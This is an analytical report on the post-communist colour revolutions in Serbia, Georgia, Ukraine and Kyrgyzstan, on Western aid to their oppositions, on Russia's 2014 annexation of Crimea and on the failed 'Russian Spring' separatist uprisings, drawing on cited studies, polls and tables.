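In 2000 Western governments spent tens of millions of dollars to help Serbia's opposition remove the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, whereas they had done little to organise the marches that brought down East Germany's rulers. Protests over rigged elections then forced out Georgia's president in 2003, stopped the Ukrainian president's chosen successor from taking office in 2004, and forced out Kyrgyzstan's president in 2005. These events became known as the colour revolutions, after Ukraine's Orange Revolution. In all four countries the opposition had some Western money and advice, and activists from one revolution helped to train those of the next.

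### Serbia in 2000

By 2000 Serbia had lost four wars under Milošević, the last in 1999, when NATO bombing forced his troops out of Kosovo. International sanctions had damaged the economy, and the state was behind on wages. *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* (Way, 2008) says Milošević called an early election for September 2000 because he feared that the damaged electricity grid would not survive the winter.

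In the winter of 1996–97, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Belgrade for 88 days because Slobodan Milošević had refused to recognise the opposition's victories in local elections. He gave way on the local results but kept power, partly by playing opposition leaders off against each other. Eighteen opposition parties agreed on one candidate in 2000. According to *Whither the Bulldozer?* (Cevallos 2001), foreign-sponsored polls showed that a united opposition could win but that voters distrusted its two best-known leaders. The parties chose Vojislav Koštunica, a nationalist whom few voters knew.

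The student movement Otpor ("Resistance"), founded in 1998, tried to make people less afraid of the government. It covered towns with its clenched-fist symbol and the slogan "He's finished!", kept its leadership secret and let local branches act on their own. After police raided its Belgrade office, Otpor announced a new delivery of leaflets, and the police confiscated boxes that turned out to be empty. Arrests of young people brought in more recruits, and the movement eventually claimed over 70,000 activists. In early 2000 Robert Helvey, a retired American colonel, taught Otpor members in Budapest how to plan a non-violent campaign. He drew on the work of the American scholar Gene Sharp, who argued that rulers depend on the obedience of groups such as the police and can lose it.

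A parallel vote count lets an opposition show quickly that officials have falsified a result. Observers record the figures at each polling station and send them to a centre that adds them up independently. The Serbian opposition and a civic group, CeSID, trained about 15,000 volunteers for this. After the vote on 24 September, their count showed Koštunica with a majority. The election commission reported that he had just under half, which would have forced a second round.

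The opposition refused a second round and called a general strike. Miners, who had long supported the ruling party, joined it. On 5 October crowds from the provinces converged on Belgrade and, with the help of a bulldozer, broke into the federal parliament. Important police and army units refused orders to fire. Opposition leaders had spent many hours getting senior officers to promise not to attack peaceful rallies. Milošević resigned on 6 October.

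Serbia's revolution was less peaceful than is commonly thought. The mayor of Čačak brought about 1,000 armed men to Belgrade, including disaffected police and soldiers. Zoran Djindjić, who planned much of the uprising, later said that an opposition must show it is ready to fight back, so that the security forces know repression carries risks.

### Three variations

The financier George Soros's foundation paid for Georgian activists to visit Belgrade in the spring of 2003. Within days of returning, they founded Kmara ("Enough") with 20 students, and it grew to about 3,000. After the parliamentary election that November, the television station Rustavi-2 ran the official results along the bottom of the screen beside an exit poll and a parallel count that showed the opposition winning (Anable 2006, *The Role of Georgia's Media—and Western Aid—in the Rose Revolution*).

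President Eduard Shevardnadze was in a much weaker position than Milošević. His party had fallen apart by early 2002, and its former leaders now led the opposition. His police had gone three months without pay. On 22 November Mikheil Saakashvili and his supporters walked into parliament carrying roses and met almost no resistance, and Shevardnadze resigned the next day. *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions* (Bunce and Wolchik, 2006) describes his removal as a coup by the opposition because he had not been on the ballot.

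After Ukraine's presidential run-off of 21 November 2004, in which officials allegedly added more than a million votes for Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych, huge crowds occupied the centre of Kyiv in support of his rival, Viktor Yushchenko. The police, who were well paid, stayed at their posts guarding government buildings but did not attack the crowds. Parliament voted no confidence in Yanukovych, and President Leonid Kuchma stopped backing him. The crisis ended when the Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new vote, which Yushchenko won by 52 per cent to 44.

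Kyrgyzstan departed furthest from the Serbian pattern. After the parliamentary election of February 2005, groups of a few hundred protesters took over government offices in the south, where underpaid police had agreed to stand aside. On 24 March government supporters attacked a rally of about 10,000 people in the capital, Bishkek. Angry demonstrators stormed the presidential palace, looting followed, and President Askar Akayev fled. Opposition leaders had been preparing for a presidential election later that year and had not planned to seize power. The new parliament stayed in place, even though its election had allegedly been fraudulent.

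### What Western money bought

Aid is best documented for Serbia. Thomas Carothers's 2001 study for the Carnegie Endowment put American public and private spending at about $40 million. Beissinger's *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* gives $41 million for the American government alone, but Cevallos found that most reports gave about $25 million. The Libertarian Institute's *Coming Up Roses*, a critical account of American involvement, provides a broad total for Georgia.

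| Country | Donor and period | Amount | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | American government and private donors, mid-1999 to late 2000 | About $40 million | Polling, independent media, a campaign to raise turnout, training for over 5,000 party activists and 10,000 election monitors |
| Serbia | European governments and foundations, same period | About the same or slightly less | Civic groups and towns that the opposition governed |
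| Georgia | American government, 2003 | About $20.4 million | All democracy aid, including voter lists and training for nearly 3,000 observers |
| Georgia | Soros's Georgian foundation, 2003 | $350,000 | Election programme, part of which supported Kmara |
| Ukraine | American government, in the years before the revolution | $65 million | Democracy programmes, largely through civic groups |

These totals include a lot of money that was not directly connected with protest. The European money for Serbia, for example, bought several million dollars' worth of heating oil for opposition-run towns, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Balkan strongman was toppled*. Cohen (2000) reported in *Who Really Brought Down Milosevic?* that Otpor itself got several hundred thousand dollars directly from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In Ukraine, Western donors helped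 the main election-monitoring group and jointly paid for two exit polls, according to The Moscow Times' *US Didn't Bankroll Yushchenko*.

The aid programme in Serbia was large for a country of its size. Carothers calculated that the American share alone, adjusted for population, would equal spending more than a billion dollars on a US election, but he called the aid a "facilitator of change, not the engine of it". Serbs had discovered and reversed the electoral fraud of 1996 before the opposition parties received much American help, and they had created Otpor themselves. Serbian politicians' statements are poor evidence of how much the aid mattered, because after the revolution they thanked officials in Washington for it and played it down at home.

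### The claim that these were Western operations

Russian officials have long described the colour revolutions as operations that Western governments ran to install friendly rulers. At a Moscow security conference in May 2014, Russia's defence ministry presented them as a new form of warfare and said the same of Ukraine's 2013–14 uprising.

Some of the evidence supports them. In late 1997 two American ambassadors and representatives of American democracy organisations met Slovak opposition leaders at Vienna airport to plan the defeat of Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, who lost the election the following year. By 1999 Western governments openly wanted Milošević gone. Their aid to the Serbian opposition was subversion as this report uses the term, because it worked through Serbs to replace a hostile government. Fourteen leaders of Pora, the Ukrainian youth movement, trained in Serbia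 at a centre set up by Otpor veterans. After the Orange Revolution, President George W. Bush met Pora's leader and supported the idea of a centre to spread such revolutions to Russia, Belarus, Moldova and Azerbaijan.

The claim fits Georgia less well. The country was among the largest recipients of American aid per head in the 1990s, and, as Ó Beacháin notes, Western governments had generously supported Shevardnadze himself. They became less enthusiastic after 2000, and in 2003 the United States announced cuts in funding. Washington also sent James Baker, a former secretary of state and an old acquaintance of Shevardnadze, to urge him to hold a fair election. If the American government had wanted him overthrown, it would have had less reason to advise him on how to avoid it.

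Russia also intervened in Ukraine, on the losing side. Russian businesspeople gave money to Yanukovych's campaign, Russian consultants worked on it, and Vladimir Putin travelled to Ukraine twice that autumn to help him, according to *Importing Revolution* (McFaul 2006). Yushchenko's campaign had more than $100 million, mostly from Ukrainian businesses. Pora's leaders estimated that foreign donors provided only about 2 per cent of its resources. They had reason to keep the estimate low, but even if the foreign share were much higher, Ukrainians would still have paid for most of the protest. Way thinks the opposition could have paid for the exit polls too.

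In a 2004 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Michael McFaul, a political scientist who later became the American ambassador in Moscow, asked whether American money had brought about the Orange Revolution and answered "Absolutely not." He gave outsiders more credit in *Ukraine Imports Democracy* (2007), which found that aid had directly helped to limit Kuchma's power and strengthen the opposition, but that it could work only where local people already wanted change. These statements are compatible because aid can contribute to an outcome that would probably have happened without it.

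### A model that spread, or governments ready to fall

Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik trace the revolutions to an "electoral model" that oppositions learned from one another. The Philippines in 1986 and Chile in 1988 provided early examples, and activists in Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia developed the model between 1996 and 1998. Under this model, the opposition unites, registers voters, gets them to the polls, monitors the count and prepares to protest. The model spread easily because it consisted of specific tasks tied to a fixed election date, and because politicians out of office stood to gain from copying it.

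Mark Beissinger gives a similar account and tests part of it. He lists 29 seriously flawed elections in 14 post-communist countries between 2000 and 2006. Protests followed 14 of the elections, and four of those protests ended in revolution. Protest was more common where local activists referred to earlier revolutions or had help from abroad, and a link this strong would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Causation may partly run the other way, though, because people already organising a protest have more reason to cite foreign examples and seek foreign help.

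Lucan Way thinks the resemblance between the revolutions is misleading. He compares them to several cars pulling into a petrol station, where the drivers have probably run out of petrol rather than copied each other. The revolutions in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan followed each country's normal election calendar, whereas in 1989 communist governments fell within weeks of one another. Observers had also seen some of the governments' weaknesses years earlier. In Ukraine, Yushchenko's bloc came first in the 2002 parliamentary election, when Kuchma's approval rating was in single figures.

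Way argues that post-communist rulers survived if they had at least one of three resources: a disciplined ruling party, security forces that had won a major violent conflict, or control over most of the country's wealth. Shevardnadze, Kuchma and Akayev had none of them. Way thinks outside pressure mattered a great deal in Serbia because bombing, sanctions and isolation left Milošević short of money to pay his supporters and led the heads of the army and secret police to desert him. He gives these pressures more weight than Otpor's methods.

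Bunce and Wolchik (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, replied that even very weak governments can last for years if nobody organises against them, and that campaigning and vote monitoring tipped very close elections. Beissinger (2009) added that weakness cannot explain why the revolutions took such similar forms or why attempts multiplied so quickly. Way (2009) accepted in reply that foreign examples were one factor but doubted they were the most important.

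Serbia gives Bunce and Wolchik only limited support, because comparing 1997 with 2000 does not isolate the effect of opposition unity. Milošević survived a divided opposition in 1997 and fell to a more united one in 2000, but in between he fought and lost a war with NATO. The closeness of the election matters less than it appears to, because Koštunica led by more than ten points and would have been the favourite in a second round.

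Their case is stronger in Ukraine, where the police were paid and cohesive. Way himself says that only very large protests could have removed the government there. In Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, the police had so little reason to defend their presidents that modest crowds were enough.

### Failed imitations

The protest figures here are Beissinger's estimates of the largest demonstration after each election.

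| Election | Largest protest | Security forces | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia 2000 | 600,000 | Refused to fire | Fell |
| Georgia 2003 | 100,000 | Offered almost no resistance | Fell |
| Ukraine 2004 | 1,000,000 | Guarded buildings but did not attack | Lost power after a new vote |
| Kyrgyzstan 2005 | 15,000 | Made way for protesters | Fell |
| Armenia 2003 | 25,000 | Suppressed the protests | Survived |
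| Azerbaijan 2005 | 20,000 | Dispersed the protests | Survived |
| Belarus 2006 | 20,000 | Arrested leaders and cleared the camp | Survived |

Way considers the size of protests a poor predictor of success. The table only partly supports him, because the three largest protests all succeeded. Below 100,000 people, however, size does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Kyrgyzstan's protests succeeded although they were smaller than the failed protests in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus. Way's best evidence is from Armenia in 1996, when more than 100,000 people protested without success against a rigged presidential election. The army, police and veterans of a victorious war against Azerbaijan sealed off the capital and arrested 250 opposition leaders.

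Belarus in 2006 is the best test of technique because its opposition followed the model more closely than Kyrgyzstan's had. It agreed on one candidate, stayed non-violent and set up tents after the vote. Its youth movement, Zubr, had help from Otpor veterans, and Bush had signed a law authorising support for Belarusian democrats in 2004. President Alexander Lukashenko was never close to losing power. The state controlled about 80 per cent of the economy and employed many people on short contracts, so those who openly opposed him could lose their jobs. Azerbaijan's opposition was divided, and its government had oil money to pay loyal security forces.

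Governments had also learned from the earlier revolutions. They restricted foreign-funded groups, founded loyal youth movements and arrested organisers before elections. In May 2005, two months after Akayev fled, Uzbekistan's security forces killed hundreds of people at a demonstration in the city of Andijan. The failures after 2005 therefore show how easily a prepared government could defeat the protesters' techniques, but not that those techniques never mattered.

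In August 2020 Lukashenko faced a much larger movement. Officials credited him with 80 per cent of the vote against Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who had stood in place of her jailed husband. Volunteers collected photographs of ballots and polling-station records that contradicted the result. More than 100,000 people marched in Minsk on several Sundays, and workers at state factories went on strike. Police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first days and beat many of them in custody. A few officers resigned, but no important unit changed sides. Putin then announced that he had formed a police reserve to send to Belarus if necessary, and Russia promised a loan of $1.5 billion.

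In 2008, Way named Belarus and Armenia as particularly vulnerable. He expected Lukashenko to have trouble holding his security services together in a crisis, but they stayed loyal in 2020. That loyalty still fits Way's broader argument, because it kept Lukashenko in power against crowds larger than Georgia's in 2003. Armenia fits his forecast better, since its leader, Serzh Sargsyan, resigned in April 2018 after less than two weeks of mass protest. Some soldiers joined the protests, and Russia did not intervene.

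### Serbia and Georgia since 2024

Two of the four countries have since had new protest movements. In Serbia, protests began after a concrete canopy collapsed at Novi Sad's railway station on 1 November 2024, killing 16 people. Students occupied their universities and demanded the documents on the station's renovation. They made decisions in open assemblies and kept opposition parties at a distance, unlike Otpor, which had worked to unite them. The prime minister announced his resignation in January 2025, but President Aleksandar Vučić stayed in office and accused foreign powers of financing a colour revolution. In February police searched the offices of several civic groups, saying they were investigating misuse of American aid.

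Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, claimed 54 per cent of the vote in October 2024, although two exit polls for opposition-leaning television channels had put it well behind. Protests grew in late November, when the government said it would not seek to open European Union membership talks until the end of 2028. Party leaders blamed a "Global War Party" that they said was trying to drag Georgia into war with Russia. The police used force and made hundreds of arrests, and apart from scattered resignations, officials stayed loyal. The government had a disciplined party and paid police, both of which Shevardnadze had lacked.

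By the end of 2025 neither government had produced evidence of foreign direction comparable with the record of Otpor's training. President Donald Trump's freeze on most American foreign aid, on 20 January 2025, was a rough test of their claims. If American money had been sustaining the protests, they should have weakened soon afterwards, but Serbia's largest demonstration took place eight weeks later, on 15 March. Independent monitors counted roughly 300,000 people and the authorities 107,000.

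In Georgia, daily protests continued through 2025, but with much smaller crowds than at the start. The crowds had begun to shrink before the freeze, and the government was also imposing heavy fines and long prison sentences, so the decline cannot be attributed to the loss of aid. The freeze is an imperfect test in both countries because European donors continued to give money and earlier grants had already paid for training. The loss of American money is more likely to weaken election monitoring and independent news, which need salaries and equipment, than to stop people from protesting.

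## Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014

The Orange Revolution kept Viktor Yanukovych from Ukraine's presidency in 2004, but he won it in 2010. In November 2013 he backed out of an association agreement with the European Union, and crowds again occupied the centre of Kyiv. In February 2014 security forces shot dead dozens of protesters. Yanukovych fled the capital on the night of 21 February, and parliament removed him the next day. By the end of March Russia had annexed Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula of about two million people and home to Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

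### Four weeks in Crimea

*Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017) dates the start of the operation to 22 and 23 February, when Russian special forces and paratroopers left their bases. On 24 February the city council of Sevastopol, home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, installed a Russian citizen as mayor while Russian armoured vehicles stood in the square. On 26 February rival crowds gathered outside the Crimean parliament in Simferopol. About 15,000 people, many of them Crimean Tatars, supported Ukraine, and several thousand supported Russia. The deputies did not vote on Crimea's status that day.

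Early on 27 February, about 50 Russian special forces soldiers posing as a local militia seized the parliament building. With armed men inside, the deputies dismissed the regional government and made Sergei Aksyonov prime minister. His party, Russian Unity, had won 4 per cent of the vote in the last regional election. Igor Girkin, a Russian paramilitary commander, later said his side had to round up reluctant deputies to vote for joining Russia. His account is fairly credible because it contradicts the official Russian story of a spontaneous local movement.

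| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Russian troops seize Simferopol airport; attack helicopters arrive |
| 1–2 March | Landing ships bring reinforcements, and Russian troops surround Ukrainian bases |
| 6 March | The Crimean parliament votes to join Russia; heavier Russian units begin crossing the Kerch Strait |
| 16 March | Referendum |
| 18 March | President Vladimir Putin signs a treaty annexing Crimea |
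| 19–25 March | Russian forces take over the remaining Ukrainian bases |
| 25 March | Russian troops board the minesweeper *Cherkasy*, the last ship in Crimea under a Ukrainian flag |

The Crimean authorities first set the referendum for 25 May, then moved it to 30 March and finally to 16 March. Voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution, but not to keep the existing arrangement. The authorities reported that almost 97 per cent had chosen Russia. On 24 March, after helicopters and airborne troops attacked Ukrainian marines near Feodosia, the Verkhovna Rada (2014), Ukraine's parliament, announced an order to move the remaining units out of Crimea.

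### Troops, deaths and defections

On paper, the Ukrainian garrison was stronger than the Russian force that surrounded it in the first days.

| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel in Crimea, late February | 15,000 to 18,800 | About 12,000 in the fleet, plus arriving units |
| Heavy ground weapons in Crimea | 41 tanks, 160 infantry fighting vehicles, 47 artillery systems | None at first |
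| Combat aircraft in Crimea | 45 MiG-29 fighters, of which four to six could fly | Eight attack helicopters from 28 February |
| Forces elsewhere | About 5,000 troops fit for combat in the whole country | 38,000 near Ukraine's border |

Kofman and colleagues count perhaps six deaths connected with the annexation. A gunman shot one of the six, a Ukrainian warrant officer, outside a base during negotiations. Another victim was Reshat Ametov, a Crimean Tatar who had protested alone outside the regional government's offices. Men in military-style jackets took him away on 3 March, and his body turned up twelve days later.

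Most of the Ukrainian garrison changed sides, but only after Russia had won. For three weeks Russian officers tried promises, threats and power cuts on the units inside the besieged bases, with little success. The navy's newly appointed commander, Denys Berezovsky, defected at the start of March, but his sailors did not follow him. After the annexation, Russia offered those who stayed their existing rank and higher pay, and most accepted. Many had homes and families in Crimea, and Ukraine had few flats for officers who left.

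Ukraine's defence minister said that 6,500 out of 18,000 soldiers and relatives chose to leave, so nearly two-thirds stayed. The share of servicemen who joined the Russian forces is less certain, because these figures include relatives, and some of the soldiers who stayed resigned instead of joining. Defections that followed the annexation cannot explain how Russia took the peninsula.

### The base and the isthmus

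Russia already had forces in Crimea, so it did not have to force its way in. A 1997 treaty allowed it to keep up to 25,000 troops on the peninsula, and in 2010 Yanukovych extended the fleet's lease until at least 2042. With 12,000 troops in place, Russia could add about 13,000 without exceeding the limit. But the treaty also required Russia to notify Ukraine of significant troop movements, as Gorenburg (2014) points out in *Crimea taught us a lesson, but not how the Russian military fights*, and Russia did not do so. The treaty therefore gave Russia only weak legal cover, but it let landing ships dock at Sevastopol in the first days without looking like an invasion fleet. Soviet garrisons had given Moscow a similar advantage in the Baltic states in 1940.

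A narrow isthmus and a few crossings beside it connect Crimea to the rest of Ukraine by land. Riot police who had defected to Russia set up checkpoints there in the last days of February. Russian troops soon joined them and dug trenches, and later brought artillery to the north of the peninsula. Russia's nearest military district was already on high alert because of the Winter Olympics in Sochi.

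Geography also gave Ukraine a possible means of pressure. Norberg (2014), in *The Use of Russia's Military in the Crimean Crisis*, noted in mid-March that the peninsula relied heavily on the mainland for water, gas and electricity. But cutting off these supplies would have worked slowly and hurt two million people whom Ukraine still regarded as its citizens.

### What Crimeans wanted

In the 2001 census, about 58 per cent of Crimea's people were ethnic Russians. Polls taken before the seizure differed widely on how many Crimeans wanted to join Russia. In surveys by the United Nations Development Programme between 2009 and 2011, 65 to 70 per cent said they would support it. In May 2013 the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, offered several options, and 23 per cent chose joining Russia, while 53 per cent chose Crimea's existing autonomy within Ukraine. In February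 2014 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 41 per cent of Crimeans wanted Ukraine and Russia to become one state.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Many Crimeans liked the idea of joining Russia when a pollster raised it, but would also accept the arrangement they had. The March 2014 referendum did not offer that arrangement, which had been the most popular option ten months earlier. Still, few residents had a strong reason to resist the Russian army. Russia's output per head was about four times Ukraine's, and it paid higher wages and pensions.

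Pro-Russian sympathies had failed to detach Crimea from Ukraine in the 1990s. Yuri Meshkov, elected president of Crimea in 1994, wanted to return the peninsula to Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, contained the separatists without force by offering Crimean elites economic incentives, and Russia's leaders could not agree on a policy. Crimea had a pro-Russian population and a Russian fleet in both decades, but Ukraine lost it only when Russian soldiers seized the Crimean parliament in 2014. The comparison is imperfect because Kuchma had a working government.

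### The meeting of 28 February

Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council met on 28 February, one day after Prime Minister Arseniy Yatsenyuk and his cabinet took office. Officials released the transcript in 2016, and Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) gives an abridged translation. The transcript is the best evidence of why the politicians held back, because they spoke before they knew the outcome, whereas later they had an interest in showing that they could not have fought.

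Ukraine's new leaders could not rely on their own forces. Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, the head of the security service, reported that many servicemen did not accept the new authorities. Yanukovych, by then in Russia, still claimed to be president, which gave officers an excuse to ignore orders from Kyiv. The acting defence minister, Ihor Tenyukh, thought that only 1,500 to 2,000 of his 15,000 troops in Crimea would obey an order to use their weapons. He explained that most were local contract soldiers who served for the money, according to RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors*. Gorenburg adds that Russian agents had almost certainly compromised Ukraine's secure communications.

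The new authorities had also alienated people whose support they needed. On 23 February parliament voted to repeal a law that gave the Russian language official status. The acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, never signed the repeal, but the vote frightened many Russian speakers. Two days later the interior minister disbanded the Berkut riot police, whose Crimean unit had just come home from fighting protesters in Kyiv. Crowds in Sevastopol greeted the men as heroes, and Russia gave them passports.

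Tenyukh worried more about the 38,000 Russian troops near Ukraine's border. If they crossed into the Chernihiv region in the morning, he said, they would be in Kyiv by evening. During the meeting, the speaker of Russia's lower house, Sergei Naryshkin, telephoned Turchynov with a warning from Putin about the treatment of Russians. Turchynov took it as a hint that Russia might send troops beyond Crimea.

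Western governments also advised restraint. UNIAN's *U.S., Germany asked Ukraine not to start active military operation in 2014* quotes Nalyvaichenko's report that the United States and Germany wanted Ukraine to avoid active operations because they expected Putin to use them to justify a large invasion. Ministers remembered that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 after Georgian forces attacked a breakaway region. Kofman and colleagues think that Western officials also mistook Russia's denials for a sign that it wanted a negotiated way out.

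Turchynov proposed martial law and cast the only vote for it. According to Euromaidan Press' *As Crimea was occupied, Western countries cautioned Ukraine against "drastic steps"* (2016), Yatsenyuk argued that martial law would amount to declaring war on Russia. Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the coalition's largest party, said that "no tank should leave the barracks" and that Russian soldiers in Crimea outnumbered Ukrainians ten to one. That ratio was correct only if she compared Tenyukh's estimate of 20,000 Russians, which was probably too high for combat troops, with the 2,000 Ukrainians he expected to fight.

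The seizure was a fait accompli, and the Russian army on the border helped protect it by deterring Ukraine from fighting back. Russia had left Ukraine with what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a war, and Ukraine chose to avoid it.

### A new kind of war?

Many early accounts treated Crimea as the first victory in a new kind of war, one that used information to achieve much of what had previously required an army. *Beyond Propaganda* quotes a description of Russian propaganda from this period as "darkly, nastily brilliant". US Army Special Operations Command's *Little Green* presents Crimea as an application of the ideas of Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, who had written in 2013 about the growing importance of non-military means. The term "hybrid war", a loose label for mixing military force with subversion, propaganda and cyberattacks, became common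 in 2014.

Kofman and colleagues, in a study for the American research organisation RAND, reject this reading. They call the operation a "decisive and competent use of military force" that benefited from "highly favorable circumstances", and they consider the information war "a sideshow". Russian broadcasts were mainly for Russians at home, and most Crimeans had been watching Russian television for years. That February, Crimeans were most alarmed by actions on the Ukrainian side, such as the language vote and a far-right leader's threat to send fighters to the peninsula.

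*Brothers Armed*, a book by Russian and Ukrainian military analysts, gives television more credit. The Moscow Times' *New Book Tells How Russia Took Crimea So Easily* (2014) reports the book's argument that years of Russian broadcasting and charity projects sustained pro-Russian feeling, and that this feeling was necessary for a swift and peaceful annexation. It may have reduced resistance, but Crimeans had watched the same channels under earlier Ukrainian governments, so television does not explain why Russia gained the peninsula in 2014.

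Deception helped Russia more than persuasion did. On 26 February Putin ordered an exercise involving 150,000 troops, which drew attention away from the units moving to Crimea. The soldiers there wore no insignia, and on 4 March Putin denied that they were Russian. Gorenburg thinks such denials caused enough confusion for Russia to secure its hold. Ukraine's leaders knew the soldiers were Russian, since Turchynov had opened the meeting of 28 February by speaking of aggression by a neighbouring state, but they did not know what Russia meant to do with Crimea.

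In an interview reported by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Michael Kofman called the military operation in Crimea "clearly planned in advance". But the RAND study takes the changing referendum dates as a sign that the political plan changed several times. It leaves open whether Russia meant to annex Crimea from the start or decided to only after taking it without a fight.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call the campaign. *Russian Capability and Usage of Hybrid Tactics During the Intervention in Ukraine* (Nagal, 2019) repeats most of the RAND study's facts but still calls it hybrid war. Subversion did play a part. Aksyonov gave the occupation a local government, as Seyss-Inquart had done in Vienna, and the Berkut supplied men when Russia had few. But before the soldiers came, Aksyonov led a minor party and had no prospect of governing Crimea.

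### Crimea as a last resort

Sanshiro Hosaka argues in *The Kremlin's "Active Measures" Failed in 2013* (2018) that Russia seized Crimea as a last resort, after active measures had failed to keep Ukraine aligned with Russia. "Active measures" is the Soviet term for covert influence through such means as planted stories, front organisations and friendly politicians.

Ukraine's foreign policy before 2014 supports Hosaka's argument. According to Chatham House, Putin wanted Ukraine to join the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union, which it could not do if it signed the EU agreement. Successive Ukrainian leaders had turned down earlier Russian-led schemes, and even Yanukovych spent most of 2013 preparing to sign with the EU.

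Russia used economic pressure and money, rather than covert influence, to get Yanukovych to change course in November 2013. He met Putin on 9 November, and Russia promised him cheap loans and gas. But Russia could not sway the Ukrainian public, and his decision set off the protests that removed him.

Viktor Yushchenko's presidency, from 2005 to 2010, is harder to fit into the argument. He wanted Ukraine to join NATO, but Russia did not seize Crimea during his term. One reason may be that Russia was less able to do it. Its army began its main reforms after the war in Georgia, and the special forces unit that took the Crimean parliament did not exist until about 2012. Yushchenko's government also never collapsed the way Yanukovych's did.

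The seizure also reduced Russia's influence in the rest of Ukraine. CEPA's *The Evolution of Russian Hybrid Warfare* argues that pro-Russian politicians would have had far more say if Russia had not occupied the regions most loyal to them. Nearly four-fifths of voters in Crimea had backed Yanukovych in 2010, and after the annexation they no longer voted in Ukrainian elections.

### If Ukrainian units had fired

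If the council had ordered the garrison on 28 February to defend its bases and retake the parliament and the airport, no more than 2,000 soldiers would have obeyed, by Tenyukh's estimate. He may have been too pessimistic, because Ukrainian pilots took off that day and deterred Russia from sending more helicopters. The Russians had no tanks, and only an incomplete naval infantry brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers were ready to fight on land. A few determined Ukrainian units could have held their bases for days and killed many Russian soldiers.

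If Ukraine had fought back, Russia might have backed down. Kofman and colleagues point out that by denying its role, Russia had kept several chances to withdraw without admitting defeat. But Russia could reinforce Crimea by sea and air faster than Ukraine could through the isthmus, and Ukraine's 5,000 combat-ready troops could not defend both Crimea and Kyiv. Russia would probably still have taken the peninsula within a few weeks, perhaps with hundreds of deaths. Ukraine's restraint explains the low death toll better than it explains Russia's success.

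An invasion of the mainland is harder to predict, though Ukraine's ministers expected one. Norberg thought that Russian forces could defeat Ukraine's in open country but might lose in the cities and would struggle to supply a long campaign. About 38,000 troops were also far too few to occupy a country of 45 million people. Russia might instead have launched a shorter attack to destroy Ukrainian units and bases, as it had done to Georgia's.

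Restraint also had a downside. In *Crimea*, Kuzio (2024) sees the full-scale war that began in 2022 as a result of weak Western responses to Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. If that is right, a bloody fight for Crimea might have made Putin more cautious, particularly if it had led to heavier sanctions. But it might also have started the larger war eight years earlier, when Ukraine had almost no army.

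## Russia's failed attempts to subvert Ukraine, 2014–2022

As Russian soldiers took over Crimea, crowds waving Russian flags tried to seize government buildings across southern and eastern Ukraine. Their supporters called this the "Russian Spring". The Ukrainian Week's *Why the Russian Spring froze up* counts eight regions that Russia hoped to win over. By the summer, the Ukrainian government had lost control of territory in only two of them, Donetsk and Luhansk, which make up the Donbas. The separatists there were losing a war.

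### The "Russian Spring"

Most people in the east had voted for Yanukovych, and Kofman and colleagues think much of the anger at his removal was genuine, although some Russians crossed the border to join the protests. On 1 March 2014 protesters seized the regional government buildings in Kharkiv and Donetsk, and on 9 March they took the one in Luhansk. They proclaimed obscure figures as "people's governors" and "people's mayors", including a car mechanic with a blog in Kharkiv. Local police regained the buildings within days and arrested several of the leaders. Men with military experience and links to Russian security services then took their places.

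A second, more violent wave began on 6 April, when armed groups occupied buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk. Separatists in Kharkiv also declared a people's republic. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it lasted about a day because special police from western Ukraine stormed the building they had occupied and regional elites supported the police. The interior minister announced about 70 arrests.

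A local activist told the Kyiv Post that pro-Russian activists in Odesa tried on 3 March to make the regional council vote for special status and ask Russia for help. The council did not do so. On 2 May, street fighting between the two sides ended in a fire at the Trade Unions House that killed 42 pro-Russian activists. The police did little to stop the violence. Afterwards both sides drew back, and the separatist movement in the city faded.

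The separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk at first held little more than two occupied buildings. On 12 April Igor Girkin, who had just come from Crimea, led armed men into Sloviansk, a town in the north of the Donetsk region. It was far from the Russian border but on the road to Donetsk, so holding it cut the government off from much of the region. His men and their allies soon took neighbouring towns.

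### Why Kharkiv held and Donetsk did not

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology's *Opinions and views of the citizens of Southern and Eastern regions* (2014), a survey conducted on 8–16 April, shows how opinion differed between the regions. The first three rows of the table combine "certainly" and "rather" answers.

| Share of respondents | Donetsk | Luhansk | Kharkiv | Odesa | Kherson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
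| Want their region to join Russia | 27.5% | 30.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Support armed seizures of buildings | 18.1% | 24.4% | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Consider Yanukovych the legitimate president | 32.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| Would resist Russian troops with arms | 11.9% | 10.7% | 19.6% | 24.9% | 36.9% |

Even in Donetsk and Luhansk, just over half of respondents opposed joining Russia. But the separatists had more people to recruit there than in Kharkiv, and far more than in Odesa. The gap between Donetsk and Kharkiv looks too small to explain why war broke out in Donetsk but not in Kharkiv, though a modest difference can have large effects when each person waits for others to act, as in the process Timur Kuran described.

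The police made a bigger difference. In Donetsk, Luhansk, Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, local officers gave way to the separatists or joined them. Ukraine's chief military prosecutor later said that about 5,000 police and 3,000 servicemen had defected. In Kharkiv, the separatists faced officers from outside the region who had no ties to them.

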